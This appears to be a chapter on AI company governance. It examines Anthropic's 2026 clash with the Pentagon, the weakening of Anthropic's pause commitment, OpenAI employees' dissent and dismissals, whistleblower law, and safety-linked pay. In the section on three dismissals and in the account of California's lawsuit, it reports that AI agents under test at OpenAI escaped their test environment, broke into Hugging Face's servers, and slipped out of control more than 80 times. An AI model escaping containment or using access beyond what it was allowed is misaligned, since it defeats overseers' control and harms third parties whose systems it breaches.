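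This makes a sudden cut-off unlikely, but a supplier's interest in stability does not always favor caution. A supplier that wants steady payments has good reason to dislike a reckless launch that ends in scandal, but it may dislike a long pause just as much. During a six-month pause in the year after September 2026, Anthropic would owe about $35 billion under its contracts, mostly for computing, while a finished model earned nothing.

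## Anthropic in 2026: pressure from the Pentagon and from competitors

In February 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, demanded that the company drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government punished it by ordering agencies to stop using its products. That same week Anthropic gave up a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, explaining that competitors might not pause. There is no sign that shareholders caused either decision, and no supplier is known to have punished Anthropic over a safety policy.

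### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so it relied on the contract.

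In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so a use could be legal and still do serious harm. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

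Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

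The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with cloud services and also sell to the military. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems.

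### The government's reasons

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In his view, the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, wanted an "approval role" in operations, and became hostile in the press. He later said that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025 when, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

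The principle behind this is serious, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Anthropic's directors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander who might have to consult a supplier during a battle has good reason to buy from another one.

That is a reason to end the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but the designation also depended on the claim that Anthropic might sabotage the military's systems. The evidence for that claim was poor. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government also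 kept discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and argued mainly that it could not trust the company.

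In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law, which dates from 2018, while the case continued. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

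The judges had indicated their views at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas worried about a model that was "still unpredictable", and that Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Katsas and Rao's concern is reasonable but applies to every large language model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit itself traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal.

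Together, the rulings appear to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but not punish contractors for using it elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are limited evidence, and Anthropic could win a rehearing and still lose.

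### What the board could and could not do

Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon and announced the refusal, but Anthropic's directors could have overruled him. Anthropic's public benefit status and the Long-Term Benefit Trust gave them good protection from investors if they supported him.

Anthropic probably could have refused without this protection. The business judgment rule would have protected an ordinary board too, and the $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which Anthropic could afford to lose. But Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that the penalty might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

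Nothing in Anthropic's charter could prevent that. Rules about who elects directors don't restrain a government that owns no shares and can also pressure a company's customers and suppliers. Anthropic had to rely on the courts, which have so far given it partial protection.

Anthropic also had some bargaining power because the government wanted Claude. Hegseth threatened to ban the company and to compel its services in the same meeting, which makes little sense unless he considered Claude valuable. A developer with a weaker model would have been easier to replace and might have given in. Anthropic's stock sold well in November while the D.C. Circuit's ruling was still in force, so the penalty did not ruin the company. Anthropic could keep to its principles partly because it was ahead of its competitors, which gives a company with principles an awkward reason to keep competing for the lead.

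### The promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. There is no evidence that the two events were connected.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Neither promise depended on what other companies did.

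Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will, for example, maintain its existing protections against people who want help making biological weapons. But it says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

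Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic also said that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strictest measures might be impossible for one company to carry out alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

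The company kept some promises to delay, but they now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
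| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic's promises don't cover a close race with a careless rival, which is when a company faces the most pressure to cut corners. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrows this gap a little by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it leaves that decision to Anthropic's own judgment.

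The July version also narrows what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic clarified that it would not count a model that kept progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed, even if the model did much of the work. The first two promises in the table apply only to highly capable models, so the narrower definition makes them harder to trigger.

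The revision gave Anthropic's trustees more power. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. These powers let trustees act directly instead of only through the directors they elect. But they are less secure than the trust's stock, because the board needs only to consult the trust before changing the policy.

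Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The criticism is largely fair. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when others keep going. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, before it would have had to pause.

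Anthropic's board approves revisions to the policy. Limits on shareholders were no obstacle to this revision, because even directors who cared only about the mission could have accepted the argument about competitors. This kind of drift is hard to identify, even for the people taking part in it, because an argument that suits the business may also be right.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's equivalent policy, its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, had already made an allowance for competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own requirements, provided it first judged that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

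OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic changed its promises because it expected competitors to be careless. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival, but this condition is weak. If protection were scored from 0 to 10, a company at 10 whose rival released a dangerous model at 3 could drop to 4 and still meet it. Most of the constraint therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI would judge for itself.

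### Whether one company's restraint helps

Fried and Reiter doubt that mission guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because "unguarded" competitors will rush to take the profitable business that guarded ones refuse. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater". Even if he was right, Anthropic's refusal had kept only its own AI from the military.

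Suppose, for example, that a product would do $100 million of harm if a careful company sold it and $120 million if a careless one did. If the careful company refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that the careless one will sell it instead. The expected harm from refusing is then $108 million, which is more than the $100 million from selling.

The result changes if the refusal can influence others. Suppose there is some chance that it leads to a law that stops everyone from selling the product. Refusing then does less harm on average than selling if that chance is above about 7.4 percent. The case for restraint at a single company therefore depends heavily on whether others follow its example.

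In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is optimistic that responsible practices can spread through competition for staff, as part of a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Employees who can easily find work elsewhere can thus push companies towards caution as well as towards profit.

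Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's influence extends beyond recruitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Governments now require what companies first did voluntarily, and Anthropic says the ideas behind these frameworks informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, however, and lawmakers might have acted anyway.

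If other companies copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they can also copy its decision to drop it. Mowshowitz describes critics asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic would not. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a related worry that American companies might rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese open-source models that will answer almost anything. The Chinese developers have little reason to follow Anthropic's example, and Anthropic's recruits are unlikely to have turned down jobs with them.

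### Amodei's legislation and the charge of capture

Fried and Reiter quote a 2023 article on OpenAI in which Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, predicted that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much cash. This is the basis of the case for public regulation. A company's charter can restrain its own investors, but a law can also restrain its competitors, so a careful company would not lose business by obeying it.

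Amodei has come to a similar conclusion about competitors, though he is more optimistic about companies. He still opposes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But in November 2026 he proposed federal legislation based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
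- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

Anthropic has already adopted some of these measures. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company observes a 14-day version of the waiting period. The law Amodei wants would make everyone wait four to six times as long. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared losing its position would behave roughly this way, accepting a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals had to accept it too.

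David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve an industry instead of the public, according to Axios in December 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some of the suspicion comes from people who want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a response to Amodei's earlier proposals in September, Noah (2026) called Trump foolish for saying that no regulation was needed but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

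Rules like these could favour Anthropic in two ways. First, compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Audits costing $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $500 million. Second, the waiting period could preserve existing leads, because a company that is four months ahead would keep that lead if every company had to wait 90 days at the same stage.

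Congress could deal with the first problem by exempting small developers, and Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. The second is harder to avoid, since any rule that slows everyone equally protects the leader. But the leader also reaches each restriction first and has the most to lose if officials block a training run. Altman and Musk, both competitors, responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals. Their support does little to settle whether the plan is regulatory capture, because they may have wanted protection from smaller rivals or may have been willing to slow down if everyone else did. The details of a bill would be better evidence, particularly who would choose the evaluators and whether a company could appeal to friendly officials for an exemption.

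A federal law would also have limited reach. It could require OpenAI and Anthropic to wait, but not a Chinese developer with no business in the United States. Amodei wants the government to negotiate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The two aims may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

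The Pentagon dispute is another reason for caution about Amodei's plan, which relies on the government to restrain companies that take too many risks. In February 2026 the government punished Anthropic for refusing to remove a safety limit. Officials with the power to block a dangerous training run could also use it against a developer they disliked. The law would need to make them give notice, publish their reasons and answer to a court. Even those protections would depend on judges willing to enforce them, since Anthropic alleges in its petition to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress had required.

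## OpenAI employees as critics, 2024 to 2026

Outside evaluators and government officials can act only on dangers they know about, and an AI company's employees usually see those dangers first. According to the superstakeholder argument, employees with equity push a company toward profit, and the staff letter of November 2023 fits that description fairly well. But since then, current and former OpenAI employees have repeatedly pressed the company to be more cautious, some at considerable personal sacrifice. A governance tool that weakened all employees could also remove this safeguard.

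### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release in which they gave up legal claims against the company and promised never to disparage it. Those who signed could not disclose that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude them from its share sales, which were almost the only way to turn its equity into cash.

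Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, expecting to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Someone with $4 million of vested equity would have had to give it all up to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, while a colleague paid only in cash would have given up nothing. Equity therefore gave employees a reason to want profit and also gave the company something to take away from its critics.

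Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. His signature made his ignorance harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove he was lying, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to disparage the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

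### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, *TIME*). Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

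They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

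The last principle is the most contentious because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the critics were a minority and most OpenAI staff seemed content.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. By his account, he had also sent directors a memo about weak security, and the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that these details came from Aschenbrenner himself. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

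Other critics left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August. The others had left one at a time, without coordinating, and there is no sign that their departures changed any major decision. Former employees had more success when they appealed to someone with power over the company. Fortune counted nine who signed the letter urging the attorneys general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general did intervene, although many other people had also asked them to.

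### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and addresses part of the 2024 letter. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for a protected disclosure, or use a contract or policy to prevent one.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for example by failing to follow the safety framework that the law requires large developers to publish. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

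Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure depends on who receives it as well as what it says. The law lists California's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

| Hypothetical disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon | Yes, if the researcher has reasonable cause to believe it |
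| The researcher tells a manager | Yes, on the same condition |
| The researcher tells a journalist or a private safety organisation | No |
| A salesperson tells the attorney general | No, but California's general whistleblower law may apply if the salesperson reasonably believes the company broke the law |

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a quick order to stop it, and recover legal fees after winning. The employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees considerably when a company offers several reasons for a dismissal.

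Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell their officers and directors about those reports at least every quarter. Such a channel could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who depended heavily on the chief executive for information.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including contractors, and apply in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Workers could report dangers to regulators, Congress or their own employer, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Like SB 53, it does not cover disclosures to private safety organisations.

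### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

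Many signatories presumably owned equity that would be worth more if AI developed quickly, so the letter is some evidence against the idea that equity makes employees indifferent to risk. But signing required very little sacrifice. The signatories did not call on their own employers to slow down alone, and they did not risk angering their bosses, since Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. A slowdown that applied to every company would also leave each one's lead roughly intact. It would be a much better test if employees were invited to sign a letter asking OpenAI to delay a profitable model while its competitors carried on.

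### Three dismissals

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

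By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, but the company did not publish the details. It had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

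The researchers gave separate explanations.

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice dangerous behaviour. He said that board members and executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
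- **Wang** said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October the three sent a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. They denied leaking information about a less monitorable model design to The Information. They also asked OpenAI to let outside auditors in as promised, to keep its models monitorable, and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They feared that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people dismissed, those still at OpenAI could no longer tell what was allowed. In Korbak's defence, they wrote that he had tried to follow the company's policies on the Hugging Face investigation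 while OpenAI was still developing them.

Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. A company has good reason to worry about employees who discuss its technology in disappearing messages, although some people set all their chats to disappear. The researchers say they never gave outsiders confidential information, but Balesni did share edited material, and OpenAI may disagree with him about which details were sensitive. The messages, the material he shared and the rules in force that day would settle most of the dispute. OpenAI may be refusing to publish them to protect its secrets or to hide a weak case.

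Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-regulation. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to explain the dismissals by 13 November and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also raised an earlier case, in which two employees had reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, according to Constantin, who cites the lawmakers' letter and *The New York Times*.

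California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. It cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, he especially needs employees who can tell him what is missing.

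### Would SB 53 have protected them?

On the public facts, the law probably did not protect disclosures by Korbak, Balesni and Wang to METR and Redwood Research, because both are private organisations. Korbak and Balesni almost certainly held jobs the law covers, and Wang probably did too. Their concerns about monitoring might also have met its standard for danger. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, told followers that he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reached a similar conclusion about the researchers' legal position, but noted that AI companies were starting to invite outside safety groups in.

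The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them partly for what they told executives or directors. Balesni says he discussed his work with both. If he showed that this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. Wang's case would depend on whether the email incident was the real reason for the dismissal or a pretext.

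The two employees who warned executives before the attack used a channel that SB 53 protects. There is no report that OpenAI punished them, but the executives apparently didn't follow their advice. The law can stop a company from retaliating against employees for giving a warning, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the warning.

### Equity and dissent

These critics show that not all employees with equity favour profit, but they don't refute the superstakeholder argument, which is about how equity changes incentives on average. Safety researchers are unusual because many joined to reduce the risks of AI, and they might have been even more outspoken if they had been paid only a salary.

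Equity can also discourage criticism from people who don't care about profit. Suppose an employee with $6 million of unvested equity thinks speaking up carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $600,000, plus any lost wages. A colleague without equity risks only the wages, and AI researchers can usually find another job quickly. OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity doesn't remove this risk, because dismissed employees normally forfeit their unvested equity.

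When cautious employees resign instead, their colleagues lose allies. The remaining staff may then be more willing as a group to take risks, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Limiting threats without silencing critics

In 2023, about 750 employees could overrule OpenAI's board by threatening to leave, whether or not they were right, because the company could not operate without them. A single researcher who reports a danger has no such power. The report matters only if it persuades a director, an official or somebody else who can act, and that person can check it first.

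OpenAI's exit agreements wrongly focused on restraining individual critics rather than mass departures. They could bar a former employee from ever criticizing the company, but they would not have stopped the staff from moving to Microsoft together, since each person could have signed the release and kept their vested equity. Non-competes would make mass departures harder, but they would also make it harder for an individual critic to leave.

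A narrower rule would target what makes a threat of mass resignation believable. OpenAI could, for example, ask a major supplier to promise not to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff as a group for 90 days after the board replaces a chief executive. Employees could still resign, apply for jobs individually and say whatever they liked about the board. The promise would need careful drafting, because agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers can violate competition law. A company could not simply ban staff letters, since federal labour law protects most non-managers who act together over their working conditions. A secret vote like Anthropic's employee ballot would at least let staff disagree with a board without their colleagues knowing how they voted.

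Protection for individual disclosure could then grow without strengthening mass threats by employees. The most useful change would be to protect employees who give relevant information to an auditor the company has appointed, within the agreed scope of the audit. Bullock's doubts about disclosures to private groups apply less here, because the company has already chosen the recipient and can require confidentiality. Companies could also be required to give written reasons before dismissing someone who works with those auditors, and to let a safety committee independent of management review those reasons.

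But a company might respond to this protection by appointing fewer auditors or narrowing their work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni already fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify giving METR less access. The protection would therefore work best alongside a law that requires outside audits and sets their minimum scope.

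## Proposals to change how employees and suppliers are paid

Audits and protection for critics help a company's overseers learn about dangers, but employees would still own stock that gains value when the company takes a profitable risk. Proposals to change pay can address motive, meaning how much employees and suppliers gain when the company puts profit first, or bargaining power, meaning how much damage they could do by leaving. Someone can have one without the other, since a receptionist with early stock may have a fortune at stake but no leverage, and an engineer paid only a salary may be impossible to replace.

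### Stock tied to safety results

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests adapting performance share units, a common form of executive pay in which the number of shares depends on results over three years. An AI company could award more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened.

The penalty would have to be large. Suppose an employee is due 10,000 shares worth $100 each, and releasing a model early would raise the share price by 40 percent. The award's value would rise from $1 million to $1.4 million. To leave the employee worse off, the company would have to cut the award by more than 28.6 percent, to fewer than 7,143 shares.

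That assumes the penalty is certain. If there is a 50 percent chance that anyone notices the safety failure within three years, the cut has to exceed 57 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, cancelling the whole award isn't enough, because the employee still gets $1.05 million on average. Stock from earlier years weakens the penalty further. An employee who already owns $3 million of vested stock would have $4.2 million after the early release even if the company cancelled the new award, compared with $4 million if the company had waited.

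A company-wide penalty also has little effect on one researcher's daily work, since one person among thousands rarely determines whether the company has an accident. It matters more when staff act together, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But it could also discourage them from reporting incidents, because if everyone loses stock when somebody reports one, the person who reports it will be unpopular. It would be safer to reward work where hiding problems doesn't help employees, such as finishing tests before a release or fixing the faults that outside auditors find.

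Safety-linked pay changes employees' incentives but not their bargaining power. It may make them easier to hire away, because an employee who has lost a third of an award has less to forfeit by resigning. A rival could also offer that employee stock with no safety conditions.

### Who would measure safety

A board or its compensation committee normally decides whether executives have met their targets. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns that a board that has drifted from the mission could manipulate a vague safety metric, and favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees in that role would face pressure from employees whose pay they could cut.

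The three-year vesting period is also too short to cover harms that appear late. Some failures, such as a biased model or a copyright violation, come to light quickly. But if the worst dangers are decades away, a researcher who contributes to them now will have collected the stock long before anyone knows. The chapter rejects much longer vesting because recruits would find it unattractive. The short period has become slightly less of a problem since 2025, because some serious failures now appear within months. A three-year award could have penalised employees for OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but not for a flaw that surfaced in year five.

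### What happened with environmental and social targets

No leading AI developer appears to tie its employees' stock to the safety of its models. The nearest evidence comes from large companies that reward executives for environmental, social and governance (ESG) results. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) found that 63 percent of S&P 500 companies did this in 2023, up from about 12 percent in 2004.

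Executives nearly always received the pay tied to ESG targets. Among the 247 companies whose results Badawi and Bartlett could classify, only six (about 2 percent) reported missing every ESG target, while executives missed every financial target at 22 percent of companies. Executives met or exceeded every ESG target at 76 percent of companies, and every financial target at 44 percent.

Excellent performance does not seem to explain this, because Badawi and Bartlett found no significant link between meeting the targets and improving on three outside measures of ESG performance. Companies where executives met every ESG target also received less support in shareholder votes on pay, which suggests that weak boards were setting easy goals. Microsoft's Satya Nadella earned part of an ESG bonus in fiscal 2022 for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees",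 a goal that a board would be unlikely to say its chief executive had missed.

The amounts tied to ESG targets were also small. In a later version of *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) report that these targets made up about 15 percent of the annual bonus and 3 percent of a chief executive's potential pay. Long-term stock and options made up 72 percent on average, so a rise of just over 4 percent in their value would cover the loss of the ESG portion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024) concludes that such targets need more weight to affect behaviour.

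Some evidence is more encouraging. Badawi and Bartlett's preliminary study of 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500, which used ChatGPT to help code the data, found that only 24 percent used ESG pay and that executives at those companies earned it less often. IESE's *ESG-linked executive pay* describes a study of nearly 4,400 companies in 21 countries, which found emerging evidence that carefully designed schemes can reduce carbon emissions.

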